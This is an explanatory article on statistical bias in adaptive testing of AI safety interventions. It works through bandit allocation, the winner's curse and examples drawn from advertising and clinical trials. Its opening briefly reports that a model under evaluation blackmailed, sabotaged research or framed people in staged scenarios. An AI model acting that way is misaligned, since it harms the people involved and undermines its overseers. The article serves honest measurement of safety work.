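# Are safety gains understated when promising interventions are tested more?

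## What does it mean to understate a safety gain?

Developers test AI models for unwanted behaviour, such as lying under pressure or blackmailing an engineer in a staged scenario. When a model misbehaves too often, they try interventions, which are changes meant to make it safer, such as new training examples or a filter on its output. To see whether an intervention works, they test the changed model and measure its failure rate, the share of tests in which it misbehaves. The safety gain is the failure rate without the intervention (the baseline) minus the failure rate with it, in percentage points.

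*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports gains of this kind at the AI developer Anthropic. The researchers put the model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it gave in 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists similar temptations lowered the rate to 15%, a gain of 7 points. The researchers then tried many variants of the training data, and the best way of generating the transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%, a gain of about 19 points.

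Whether a figure like 19 points is more likely to be too large or too small depends partly on how a developer divides tests among the candidates and how it chooses which candidate's result to headline. These two choices can shift the reported gain in opposite directions. With several candidates and a limited budget, a developer has good reason to run more tests on those that look promising.

### True and measured gains

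No developer can test a model in every situation it will meet. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions in a test set as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. The true failure rate is the average over that population, while the measured failure rate is the average over the questions in the test set, and the two will almost never be exactly equal.

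Chance affects a model's score in two ways. The evaluator may draw questions that are harder or easier than usual. The model's answers also vary, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it may fail a question on one attempt and pass it on the next. Miller writes the score on question i as s = x + ε, where x is the average score the model would get if it answered that question many times and ε is the chance difference between a single answer's score and that average. Asking the same question repeatedly reduces only the variation from ε. This variation can make two evaluations of the same model differ by more than the published gap between two different models, according to the paper on the statistics library *evalci* (2026).

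The true rate depends on what one wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in broader accuracy, because estimates of broader accuracy have extra uncertainty from which questions ended up in the benchmark. For safety, the broader rate is usually the one that matters, because users will ask questions outside the test set. The true gain is therefore the drop in the failure rate across that broader universe.

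The typical size of the chance error in an average is its standard error. For tests that a model either passes or fails, Miller gives the formula

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the failure rate and n the number of tests. With a failure rate of 30% and 100 tests, this comes to 4.6 percentage points. About 95% of the time the measured rate will lie within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, so anywhere from 21% to 39%. If the baseline is 40%, a true gain of 10 points could easily show up as 3 or as 17. Quadrupling the tests to 400 only halves the standard error, to 2.3 points.

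This is the favourable case, in which the developer knows the baseline exactly. If the 40% also came from 100 tests on a separate set of questions, it would have a standard error of 4.9 points, and the gain would have a standard error of 6.7 points, the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. Testing both versions of the model on the same questions usually reduces the gain's standard error, because a hard question tends to be hard for both. But questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, and then the simple formula understates the error. Miller found that the correct standard error on one reading-comprehension test was three times the simple one.

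### Chance error and bias

Imagine that a developer could run the whole study again from the beginning, thousands of times, with fresh luck each time. The measured gains would scatter, and the scatter is the chance error. They would also have an average. The bias is that average minus the true gain:

bias = E[measured gain] − true gain,

where E stands for the average over repetitions. If the true gain is 10 points and the repetitions average 9, the bias is −1 point, and the procedure understates the gain. Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2021), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I*, a review of how to estimate treatment effects in clinical trials that change course as results come in, quote a similar definition from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA): "a systematic tendency" of the estimate to miss the true value.

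Repeating the whole study means repeating the early tests, the decision about which intervention gets more of them, the later tests, and the choice of what to report. If we imagine repeating only the last batch of tests, with every earlier decision held fixed, we compute a different average and may find no bias.

It also follows that nobody can determine the bias from a single result. With a standard error of 4.6 points, a procedure with a bias of −1 point will still produce many overestimates. Calling a gain understated is a claim about the procedure that produced it. The biases discussed here arise even when every test is scored correctly, unlike the more familiar bias created by a grader that misses every tenth failure.

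In a single study, a one-point bias matters little next to a chance error of 4.6 points. It matters more when someone averages many studies. Over 100 independent studies like this one, the chance error in the average gain falls to about half a point, while a bias that all of them share stays at one point. The FDA's draft guideline on trials of this type, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), asks drug companies to evaluate both bias and variability. Where the two trade off, it generally expects little or no bias in the main estimate.

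As Robertson and colleagues note, an estimator can be too low on average without being too low in most repetitions, if its underestimates are rarer but larger than its overestimates. Statisticians call an estimator median-unbiased if it is as likely to overshoot as to undershoot. In what follows, "bias" refers to the average error.

Bias also depends on which repetitions are counted. Unconditional bias averages over all of them, while conditional bias averages only over those with a given outcome, such as those in which a certain treatment looked best halfway through and went on to the next stage. The same estimator can have a negative unconditional bias and a positive conditional bias, and most of the apparent paradox in this subject comes from confusing the two.

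### Fixed and adaptive allocation

Under fixed allocation, the developer decides how many tests each intervention gets before seeing any results. The average over those tests is then an unbiased estimate of the intervention's true failure rate. Most people's intuitions about averages come from this textbook case.

Under adaptive allocation, earlier results determine which intervention gets the next tests. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach in evaluating translation systems, where human graders are expensive. Graders usually score every system on the same number of items, so they spend much of their time on systems that are clearly not among the best. In the paper's method, they first grade every system on a few items and then focus on the leaders, which distinguishes the top systems better for the same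 money. A safety team ranking interventions faces the same kind of problem.

Their method is a bandit algorithm, a rule that divides a limited number of trials among options according to the results so far. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", so the literature calls the options "arms" and the trials "pulls". One simple rule, epsilon-greedy, nearly always tests the current leader and occasionally tests an option at random. Another, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each option's average so far, with larger bonuses for options that have had fewer tests, and then tests the option with the highest total.

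Medicine has used the idea for longer. In response-adaptive randomisation, doctors assign more of the incoming patients to the treatments that are doing well. In a "drop-the-loser" trial, they stop giving the worst treatments. The FDA draft covers only changes that the trial's protocol sets out in advance. AI developers need no such protocol, but they are also allocating adaptively if they see a good early score and decide on the spot to run that intervention again. The bias is still there without a written rule, and it is harder to calculate because nobody can say exactly what would have happened if the early scores had been different.

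An evaluator can also look for bad results. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) gives extra trials to scenarios in which an AI agent seems likely to do serious damage. With 6% of the full trial budget, this approach found 86% of what a perfectly informed evaluator could have found, and 3.5 times as much as spreading the same number of trials evenly. A "promising" scenario here is one with many failures, so it helps to state whether a higher score is better or worse.

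### The sign convention

Most of the theory assumes that higher scores are better. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, for instance, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) have in mind the benefit of a drug or the sales from a version of a web page, so a negative bias makes a good thing look smaller than it is. For failure rates, lower is better. When the extra tests go to the interventions with the fewest failures, the theorem implies that measured failure rates are too high, so models look less safe than they are. Readers who apply "negative bias" directly to failure rates will wrongly conclude that models look safer than they are.

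The safety gain restores the usual direction, since a larger gain is better. With a known baseline of 40%,

measured gain = 40 − measured failure rate,

and so the bias of the gain is the bias of the failure rate with its sign changed. If an intervention truly fails 30% of the time and its measured rate averages 31% over repetitions, the failure rate is biased upwards by one point and the gain is biased downwards by one point. "Too low", "downward" and "understated" will always refer to the gain.

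Some papers use a relative score instead. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score a method closes. Reducing failures from 40% to 30% closes a quarter of that gap. As long as the baseline is known, this only rescales the gain, so if the gain is biased downward, the relative score is too.

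### Four equal interventions

In a small example, the baseline model fails 40% of the time, and the developer knows that figure exactly. Each of four interventions, A to D, truly cuts the failure rate to 30%, a gain of 10 points. The developer, who does not know this, runs 100 tests on each intervention, runs 300 more on the one that looks best, and adopts it. Each intervention's pooled average is taken over all its tests, early and late.

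Real interventions are not equally good, of course. Making them equal means that any difference in their scores is luck, and that any departure from 10 points in the long-run average comes from the procedure. One run of the study might go like this (the counts are invented, but ordinary for these rates):

| Intervention | Failures in first 100 tests | Failures in 300 more tests | Pooled failure rate | Measured gain |
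|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | none run | 34% | 6 points |
| B | 25 | 89 | 28.5% | 11.5 points |
| C | 31 | none run | 31% | 9 points |
| D | 32 | none run | 32% | 8 points |

Three different numbers could now go into a report as "the safety gain".

One is the score of an intervention named in advance. For example, another laboratory may already use C and want to know how well it works. It will look up C's score whatever the results, and in this run it finds a score of 9 points. The relevant bias is unconditional, meaning that it is averaged over all runs, whether or not C came first and received 300 more tests.

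A second is the average over all the interventions tried, which suits a reader who wants to know how well this type of intervention works in general. Each intervention counts once, however many tests it had, so the average here is 8.6 points. Because the four interventions are identical, this average has the same bias as the score of any one of them chosen in advance, but it varies less.

The third number, 11.5 points, is the score of the intervention picked. It is the number a developer is most likely to announce and the one that matters to anyone who will use the resulting model. Its bias is conditional because B's score enters the average only in runs where B won the first round.

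The first and third numbers can be the same in a given run. If the other laboratory had been using B, it would also have read 11.5 points from the same 400 tests. The two numbers would still have different biases, because that laboratory would also have looked up B in all the runs where B did badly, while the developer would not have.

Whether safety gains are understated therefore depends on which of the three is meant. Nie and colleagues proved that the first is too low on average when better early results lead to more tests, which makes the second too low as well. The third is subject to the winner's curse, the overstatement that results from reporting the best of several noisy scores. In *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) called the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners because its theorem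 covers an option fixed beforehand, while practitioners usually want to know about an option chosen using the data.

AI safety researchers sometimes say which number they are reporting. Chen and colleagues had AI agents invent and test training methods against failures such as deception, and compared the best method for each failure with ideas from human researchers. They point out that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and so is "biased upwards". Their point is about the third number, and the typical method among those 150 could still have a score that is unbiased, or even too low.

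## Why does testing promising interventions more lower their average score?

The other laboratory will look up intervention C's score whatever the results. C's true gain is 10 points, but its first 100 tests will give a figure that is a few points too high or too low. For example, a measured gain of 14 points is about as likely as one of 6.

At 14 points C looks promising, and the developer runs 300 more tests on it. Luck in the first 100 tests has no effect on the next 300, which show a gain of 10 points, give or take some new chance error. The pooled average is then about

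(100 × 14 + 300 × 10)/400 = 11 points.

At 6 points, C looks poor, so the developer spends the 300 tests on another intervention and C's score stays at 6. The average of 11 and 6 is 8.5, which is 1.5 points below the true value.

The early errors, +4 and −4, would have cancelled, but the extra tests shrank the positive error to +1 and left the negative one unchanged. This bias appears only when the number of tests depends on the early error. If the developer had run the extra tests after both starts, C would have ended at 11 or 9, and if after neither, at 14 or 6. Both pairs average 10.

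The extra tests helped, since 11 is a better estimate than 14. The bias comes from C, whose score is too low on average because nobody ran the tests that would have corrected the 6.

A pooled average over N tests gives each test a weight of 1/N. Each of C's first 100 tests therefore counts for 1/400 of the final score after the good start and 1/100 after the bad start. Because high early scores lead to more testing, they end up with less weight in the average than low early scores do.

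### Three tests, worked in full

Suppose a test scores 1 if the model behaves safely and 0 if it does not. An intervention's average score is then one minus its failure rate. If the baseline is known, underestimating the average score understates the gain by the same amount.

Nie and colleagues work out a case small enough to check by hand. Two options behave safely with probabilities m1 and m2. Each gets one test, the option with the higher score gets a third test, and a tie goes to option 1. If both probabilities are 0.5, there are four equally likely ways for the first two tests to turn out:

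| Option 1's first score | Option 2's first score | Third test goes to | Option 1's expected average | Option 2's expected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | option 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | option 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | option 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | option 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| | | **Average of the four** | **0.4375** | **0.4375** |

Both options truly score 0.5, so both have a bias of −0.0625, or 6.25 percentage points.

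All of it comes from the third row. Option 1 gets two tests in every other row, and if it always got two, its average would be unbiased. In the third row it misses its second test and stays at 0, when a second test would have lifted it to m1/2 on average. That row has probability (1 − m1)m2, so

bias of option 1 = −½ m1(1 − m1)m2.

Option 2 normally gets one test, and one test is also unbiased. In the third row it gets an extra test after a perfect start, which lowers its expected average from 1 to (1 + m2)/2, a drop of (1 − m2)/2. Hence

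bias of option 2 = −½ m2(1 − m2)(1 − m1).

Each option here shows one half of the asymmetry. Option 1's average stays too low because it starts badly and isn't tested enough afterward to correct that, while further testing brings option 2's average back down after a good start.

Both biases are negative whenever the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, but the better option can be underestimated more. With m1 = 0.9 and m2 = 0.8, the bias is −3.6 points for option 1 and −0.8 points for option 2.

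### The theorem and its two conditions

The general version allows any number of options and has T rounds of testing. In each round, a selection rule f takes all the results so far, plus a random draw ω if the rule involves chance, and returns the option to test next. H is the full history of results, H(k) is the results of option k, and H(−k) is the results of all the others. Nie and colleagues require two things of the rule.

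They call the first condition Exploit. Take two possible histories of option k, H(k) and H′(k), with the same number of tests and with the average of H′(k) at least as high. Hold H(−k) and ω the same. Then

if f(H(k), H(−k), ω) = k, then f(H′(k), H(−k), ω) = k.

The condition means that if the rule would test k with the lower average, it would also test k with the higher one. It compares only histories of equal length, so a rule may still favour options that have had few tests, as the upper confidence bound does.

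The other condition is Independence of Irrelevant Options. Let H and H′ differ only in the results of option k. For every other option i,

Pr[f(H) = i, given f(H) ≠ k] = Pr[f(H′) = i, given f(H′) ≠ k].

This condition means that when the rule doesn't choose k, k's results don't affect which other option it tests. A developer breaks the condition if poor scores for C also discourage her from testing D because both use the same training data. With only two options the condition is unnecessary, since not testing one means testing the other.

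Under these conditions, Nie and colleagues prove that

E[average score of option k after T rounds] ≤ true mean of option k

for every option k and every T. The two sides are equal only if the number of tests k receives does not depend on k's own results.

This result applies to a fixed option at a fixed time. The option is fixed if somebody chooses k without looking at the scores, as the other laboratory does with C. The time is fixed if the developer sets the total number of tests across all options in advance, although the number that go to k still depends on chance. If the developer stops the study once some score looks good enough, the time is not fixed, and the theorem no longer determines the direction of the bias.

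The bias in the theorem is also unconditional, or "marginal" in the terminology of *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020). The average includes outcomes in which the developer drops k immediately, so a reader who knows that k won cannot apply the theorem to k's score.

### Why the bias cannot be positive

The two histories of C illustrate the theorem but don't prove it, since a rule for choosing tests might still leave the upward errors in the average. Nie and colleagues exclude this possibility by looking for the rule that would raise option k's average score the most.

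They first hold fixed the random draws and the results that the other options would give if tested, so that only k's own scores vary. This is possible because, under Independence of Irrelevant Options, k's scores can delay the tests of other options but cannot change their order. The number of tests k gets then depends only on k's scores.

Now take, among all the rules that satisfy Exploit, one that makes k's expected average as high as possible. Suppose that under this rule k gets more tests on some paths than on others. There must then be a last score that makes a difference. Say it is the score on k's test number l, where a lower score leads to n tests in total and a higher score to n′. Exploit rules out n being larger than n′, so n is smaller. On the lower branch the expected final average is

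(sum of the first l scores + (n − l)μ)/n,

where μ is k's true mean, and the higher branch has the same formula with n′. Each is a mixture of the average so far and the truth, and more tests shift the mixture towards the truth.

The average so far is lower on the lower branch, so either that average is below μ, or the average on the higher branch is above μ, or both. In the first case, a few more tests on the lower branch would raise the expected final average. In the second, fewer tests on the higher branch would preserve more of the excess. Either change brings n and n′ closer together, so the rule still satisfies Exploit, but it now gives k a higher expected average than the rule that was supposed to maximize it, which is a contradiction. The maximizing rule must therefore give k the same number of tests on every path, which is fixed allocation and has zero bias. Any rule that satisfies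 Exploit and lets k's results affect its number of tests has negative bias.

### A weaker condition that covers the common algorithms

Shin and colleagues replaced the two conditions with a weaker one, which they call optimistic sampling. The definition treats every result an intervention could ever give as listed in advance in a column, with each test uncovering the next entry. A rule is optimistic if raising any single entry in an intervention's column, with everything else unchanged, never reduces the number of tests the intervention has had by a given round.

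Exploit and Independence of Irrelevant Options together imply optimistic sampling, but a rule can be optimistic without satisfying both. For example, a rule that gives recent scores more weight than old ones violates Exploit, because it can skip an intervention that has a high unweighted average but poor recent scores. The rule is still optimistic, because raising any one of an intervention's scores never leads to fewer tests of that intervention.

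Epsilon-greedy and upper confidence bound algorithms are optimistic. Thompson sampling tests each option with the probability that it is the best one given the results so far. It is also optimistic, at least under the usual statistical models for pass/fail and bell-shaped scores. The rule in the study with four equal interventions is much cruder, but it is optimistic too, because turning one of B's early failures into a pass can only help B get the 300 extra tests.

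The proof by Shin and colleagues relies on the fact that an average over N tests gives each score a weight of 1/N. If a higher score never leads to fewer tests, it never leads to a larger weight, so scores above the true mean tend to count for less than scores below it. Their 2020 paper extends the result from averages to any quantity that never falls when a score rises. For example, if graders rate answers for safety from 1 to 10, the share of answers rated 8 or higher will also be too low on average.

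### The covariance identity

The theorem gives only the direction of the bias. An exact formula uses the covariance between the final average and the number of tests. Bowden and Trippa derived it in *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials* (2015) for trials with a fixed total number of patients, and Shin and colleagues extended it to studies whose length depends on the results.

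Let N be the number of tests an intervention receives, S the sum of its scores, A = S/N its average score and μ its true mean score. Assume that N ≥ 1 and that E[N] is finite.

The derivation starts from a single test. The decision to run the test depends only on earlier results, so whatever those were, the new score still equals μ on average. Each test therefore adds zero, in expectation, to the running total of score minus μ. Adding up all the tests gives

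E[S] = μE[N].

This is a version of Wald's identity, which statisticians first used for a single series of observations that stops at a random time. Shin and colleagues proved this version for several options tested adaptively.

Since S = A × N, the identity also says that E[A × N] = μE[N]. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so

Cov(A, N) = E[A × N] − E[A]E[N] = (μ − E[A])E[N].

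Dividing by E[N] and changing the sign gives

bias = E[A] − μ = −Cov(A, N)/E[N].

For intervention C, N was 400 or 100, averaging 250, and the measured gain was 11 or 6. Their covariance is 375, and −375/250 is −1.5 points, as before.

The formula holds for any rule that sets the number of tests. If higher averages go with more tests, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. If evaluators retest the worst performers instead, the covariance is negative and the bias is positive. Under fixed allocation, the textbook case, the number of tests does not vary, so the covariance is zero and the average is unbiased.

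### Where the missing points went

Moving everything in Wald's identity to one side gives

E[N × (A − μ)] = 0.

An intervention's error averages to zero when weighted by its number of tests. C's score ended one point too high with 400 tests or four points too low with 100, and 400 × 1 equals 100 × 4. The pooled tests are therefore unbiased, and no safe answers are missing from them. The bias appears only when a score based on 100 tests counts as much as one based on 400.

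The same holds for the sum over all interventions. In the invented run with four equal interventions, the plain average of the four measured gains was 8.6 points. Across all 700 tests, however, the developer saw 211 failures, which is a failure rate of 30.1% and a gain of 9.9 points. A single run proves little, but over many repetitions the gain calculated from all 700 tests would average exactly 10 points, while the plain average of the four gains would average less than 10.

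When the interventions are not equally good, an average weighted by tests estimates the average of their true gains weighted in the same way. Better interventions usually get more tests, so this average will be higher than the gain of a typical intervention. Weighting also doesn't help a laboratory that wants to know about C alone, because it has only one score for C and nothing to weight it against.

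### What the simulations found

Nie and colleagues also measured the bias by simulation. One simulation used three options with bell-shaped scores, a standard deviation of 1 and true means of 2, 1.5 and 1. An upper confidence bound algorithm called lil' UCB divided 500 tests among the options, and the researchers repeated this 1,000 times. Across the repetitions, the average score for each option was lower than its true mean.

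Nie and colleagues then doubled and tripled the means, which moved the options further apart. The bias of the second-best option grew, while the bias of the worst option grew and then shrank. They suggest that the bias depends on how much a bad score lowers an option's chance of further tests. One bad score barely affects that chance when two options are close, and an option that is far behind will get few further tests whatever it scores. The bias is largest in between, where a run of bad luck decides whether the tests continue. They offer this as a hypothesis, but it fits the covariance formula, which gives a large bias only if the number of tests responds strongly to the score.

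The bias also depended on the algorithm. Under lil' UCB, the best option's bias soon faded because that option ended up with most of the tests regardless of its early luck. Under the greedy rule, which always tests the current leader, the best option's bias levelled off but persisted, because a developer can permanently abandon that option after a few unlucky tests. The middle option had the largest bias under this rule, and the worst option had the smallest.

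Nie and colleagues showed the mechanism directly in a simulation with two options and 1,000 tests. They recorded the error in the better option's estimated average after the first 100 tests, then counted how many more tests that option received. It received fewer in the runs where the early estimate was far too low.

The researchers used simulations to measure how often most of the scores in a single study are too low. They ran each of four algorithms 10,000 times on five options with true means from 0.25 to 1, stopped each run after 100 tests, and counted how many of the five averages were below the true mean. For comparison, the last row of the table shows what fixed allocation would produce if each average is as likely to be too high as too low.

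| Algorithm | At least three of five too low | All five too low | None too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 66% | 8% | 2% |
| lil' UCB | 74% | 8% | 1% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 59% | 5% | 2% |
| Thompson sampling | 67% | 7% | 1% |
| Fixed allocation (calculated) | 50% | 3% | 3% |

In these simulations, adaptive allocation made it likely, though far from certain, that most options would look worse than they were. Epsilon-greedy came closest to fixed allocation, probably because it picked options at random a tenth of the time, so options with unlucky early results could be tested again. With two options, both averages were too low in 29% to 39% of runs, compared with 25% under fixed allocation. The theorem covers each option separately, and Nie and colleagues left open what can be proved about several at once.

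### Earlier sightings in advertising and medicine

Others had noticed the effect before anyone proved it in general. In 2013, Xu, Qin and Liu, in *Estimation Bias in Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms for Search Advertising*, studied a search engine that must learn how often users click on each advertisement. A bandit algorithm is a natural choice for the learning period, since it shows poor advertisements less often. The search engine also needs the click rates afterwards, to set prices. In the auction they consider, the winning advertiser pays, for each click,

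(runner-up's bid × runner-up's click rate)/winner's click rate.

Xu and his co-authors argued informally, as others later did, that further showings of an ad correct an overestimate of its click rate, while an underestimate persists. The runner-up in an auction is shown less than the winner, so the estimate of its click rate tends to stay too low and the winner pays too little.

In their simulations, the resulting loss of revenue was large and did not disappear with a longer learning period. Showing all advertisements equally often would avoid the bias but waste showings on poor ones. They suggested keeping a second set of click records that the algorithm never uses to choose advertisements, and found that this reduced the loss even though it set aside half of the data. They also described an upward bias similar to the winner's curse.

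Medical statisticians found the same problem in trials that favour the more successful treatment. Bowden and Trippa simulated a design that assigns treatments by drawing balls from an urn, which starts with one ball for each of two treatments. Each patient gets the treatment on a ball drawn at random. The doctors then put the ball back and add another, for the same treatment if it succeeded or the other if it failed. In simulated trials of 25 patients, the estimated success rates of both treatments were always too low on average. The bias was larger for the less effective treatment and grew with the difference in effectiveness.

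This last finding matters for safety gains because they are measured as differences. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) simulated 148-patient trials in which a standard treatment worked for 30% of patients and a new one for 50%. One bandit rule gave the standard treatment to only 19 patients on average. Trials using the tested rules underestimated both success rates, but the standard treatment's by more, so they overestimated the new treatment's advantage. *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* reports the same pattern in simulated 75-patient trials, where the estimated treatment effect was biased by as much as 20 percentage points.

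For an AI developer, the standard treatment corresponds to the unmodified model. If tests are allocated to it by the same rule as to the interventions, it will usually perform worst and get few of them. Its measured failure rate will then be too high on average, perhaps by more than the interventions' rates are, so the measured gain can be too large even for an intervention chosen in advance. The gain is certain to be biased downward only if the developer already knows the unmodified model's failure rate or gives that model a number of tests that doesn't depend on the results.

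## Why is the winner's score still too high?

The other laboratory looks up C's score whether C did well or badly, but a developer usually tries several interventions and reports the one that did best. Choosing the best result reverses the direction of the error, because the winner of a noisy comparison has usually had some luck.

In the study with four equal interventions, every true gain is 10 points, so the first 100 tests on each produce four measured gains scattered around 10. The highest falls below 10 only if all four do, which happens about one time in sixteen. The leader's score is therefore too high on average, even though 100 tests give an unbiased estimate for any single intervention considered alone. The 300 further tests reduce this error but don't remove it, because the final score still includes the first 100.

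Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this problem in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option will be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. They attributed this shortfall to choosing the highest estimate, and suspected that the resulting disappointment makes decision makers sceptical of such analyses.

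Smith and Winkler cite several earlier versions of this argument. In 1971, Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote that when oil companies bid for drilling rights, the company that most overestimates the oil tends to win, and then finds less than it paid for. The name "winner's curse" comes from these auctions. In *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (1984), Harrison and March argued similarly that organisations should expect to be disappointed by the projects they choose.

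### The four interventions, solved

The average of 100 pass/fail tests follows a bell curve closely enough to make the example a short calculation. Let s be the standard error of a first-round score, here 4.6 points. Let e be the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For four draws e is 1.03. The leader's first-round score is then too high by

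s × e = 4.6 × 1.03 = 4.7 points

on average, so the first 100 tests alone would show a gain of 14.7 points.

The developer picks the leader before running the 300 later tests, so luck in those tests played no part in the choice. They show a gain of 10 points on average. Pooling all 400 tests gives

(100 × 14.7 + 300 × 10)/400 = 11.2 points,

which is 1.2 points too high.

Each first-round score is unbiased, so the four errors must add up to zero on average. If the leader's error is +4.7, the other three total −4.7, or about −1.6 each. Nobody tests those three again, so their average measured gain stays at 8.4 points.

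An intervention named in advance leads the first round in a quarter of all studies and loses in the rest. Its bias is therefore ¼ × 1.2 − ¾ × 1.6, or about −0.9 points.

With n tests of each intervention in the first round and m more for the leader, the general formulas are:

| Score | Bias | Bias in the example | Average measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, first 100 tests | +se | +4.7 | 14.7 |
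| Leader, all 400 tests | +se × n/(n + m) | +1.2 | 11.2 |
| Leader, 300 later tests only | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Each dropped intervention | −se/(K − 1) | −1.6 | 8.4 |
| Any intervention named in advance | −se × m/(K(n + m)) | −0.9 | 9.1 |

The figures are consistent in two ways. The unweighted average of the four final errors is (1.2 − 3 × 1.6)/4 = −0.9, the same as before. When each error is weighted by its number of tests, the leader's excess is 400 × 1.18 = 472 and the combined shortfall of the other three is 3 × 100 × 1.57 = 471. These cancel apart from rounding, as the covariance identity implies.

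Both biases come from the same luck in the first round. A reader who compares the winner with a typical loser sees a difference of nearly 3 points between interventions that work equally well.

More later tests reduce the winner's curse but worsen the other bias. As m grows, the leader's error shrinks towards zero, while the bias of an intervention named in advance moves towards −se/K, or −1.2 points. The two are the same size here when m = Kn = 400.

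*On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) gives an extreme case. An experimenter tests two identical options once each, uses the results to pick one, and tests only that one from then on. The average for the option with more tests converges to its true value. But any option named in advance has a 50% chance of being tested only once, however long the experiment lasts.

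More candidates make the winner's curse worse, but slowly. The value of e is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten and about 2.5 for a hundred.

### When picking outweighs allocation

The calculation assumed bell curves and equal gains. In their paper on the sign of the bias, Shin and colleagues prove a result that needs neither assumption. They separate the choice of what to test next from the choice of what to report. Reporting is "optimistic" if a reported intervention would still have been reported had any of its scores been higher. Reporting the intervention with the highest average is an example.

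Optimistic sampling on its own makes averages too low, and optimistic choosing on its own makes the chosen average too high. To find the net effect of both, take an intervention k that gets N tests, and define a weight w. If the developer picks k, w is 1/N, and otherwise it is zero. Then:

- If raising one of k's scores can never lower w, k's average is too high, or at best unbiased, over the studies in which the developer picks k.
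- If raising one of k's scores can never increase w, k's average is too low, or at best unbiased, over those studies.
- If w can move either way, the theorem does not settle the direction.

The proof replaces one score at a time. Take a test of k with score x, and let x′ be an independent second draw from the same distribution. Let w′ be the weight that would have resulted from x′, with everything else unchanged. The decision to run this test came before its score, so the replacement cannot affect it. If a higher score never lowers the weight, w − w′ and x − x′ never have opposite signs, and so

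(w − w′)(x − x′) ≥ 0.

Because x and x′ are interchangeable, multiplying out and averaging gives E[wx] ≥ E[wx′]. Since x′ had no influence on w, E[wx′] equals E[w]μ, where μ is k's true mean. Each test therefore contributes an expected error E[w(x − μ)] of zero or more. These contributions add up to k's error over the studies in which the developer picks it. If a higher score never raises the weight, the same steps show that each contribution is zero or less.

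In the running example, the intervention the developer adopts always has 400 tests, so w is either 0 or 1/400. A better early score can raise w from 0 to 1/400, but a later score cannot change it. The winner's pooled average is therefore too high, whatever the true gains are and whichever intervention wins. For an intervention named in advance, w is always 1/N, and a better score can only reduce it, so the theorem also implies the downward bias.

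This is why Shin and colleagues objected to the title of Nie and colleagues' paper. They imagine an analyst who uses average results from a bandit algorithm to estimate the value of the options it tested most. Having read that adaptively collected data have a negative bias, the analyst might assume these estimates are cautious, which would be "a possibly false sense of comfort". These options could then do worse in use than the analysis suggested.

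The theorem no longer covers the running example if the developer runs the 300 extra tests on the leader but then adopts whichever intervention has the highest pooled average. If the leader does badly in its later tests, C might win with only 100 tests, and w would be 1/100. If C had scored slightly higher in the first round, it would have led, received the extra tests and perhaps won with a w of only 1/400. A higher score can therefore raise or lower w. When the true gains are equal, however, this developer still overstates the gain by at least 1.2 points on average, because the highest pooled average is never below the leader's.

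### A bandit algorithm that always overstates its winner

In Nie and colleagues' simulation, the algorithm lil'UCB underestimated all three options on average. Shin and colleagues proved that, on average, the same algorithm always overestimates the option it reports. Both results can hold because Nie and colleagues fixed the total at 500 tests and counted every option, whether or not it had done well.

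In its full form, lil'UCB looks for the best option and decides for itself when to stop. It chooses tests by the upper confidence bound rule and stops once some option has had at least

1 + λ × (tests of all other options together),

where λ is a number set in advance, and then reports that option. This procedure combines adaptive sampling, stopping and choosing, so it was not obvious which way the net bias would go.

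Suppose lil'UCB reports option k, but one of k's scores had been higher. The algorithm would have tested k at least as often by every point in the study, so k would have reached the required share no later. It would still have won, with no more tests than before. A better score therefore never lowers w, so k's average is too high. The proof holds for any number of options and any distribution of scores.

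Shin and colleagues also ran lil'UCB 10,000 times on each of three sets of options. Each set had options with true means of g, 0 and −g, where g was 1, 3 or 5 depending on the set, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 1. The winner's reported average was too high in every set, and the bias grew with the gap between options. When the gap is larger, testing ends sooner, so the average includes fewer scores and lucky ones raise it more.

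They did not settle whether other algorithms for finding the best option also overestimate it, but they gave a reason to expect this. An efficient algorithm should need fewer tests to recognise an option with better scores, in which case w rises with the scores.

### Opposite biases in the same score

A year later, Shin and colleagues proved a similar result for sequential halving. This algorithm divides its budget equally among several rounds. In each round it tests all remaining options equally often and then drops the worse half, until one is left. For every option, they found:

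- Over all studies, the option's average is too low.
- Over the studies in which it loses, its average is too low.
- Over the studies in which it wins, its average is too high.

The running example cuts more harshly, from four options to one in a single step, and its biases of −0.9, −1.6 and +1.2 points follow the same pattern. The pattern also holds for options that are not the best. In 100,000 simulated runs with true means of 1, 0.5 and 0, the middle option's scores were too high when it won and too low when it lost.

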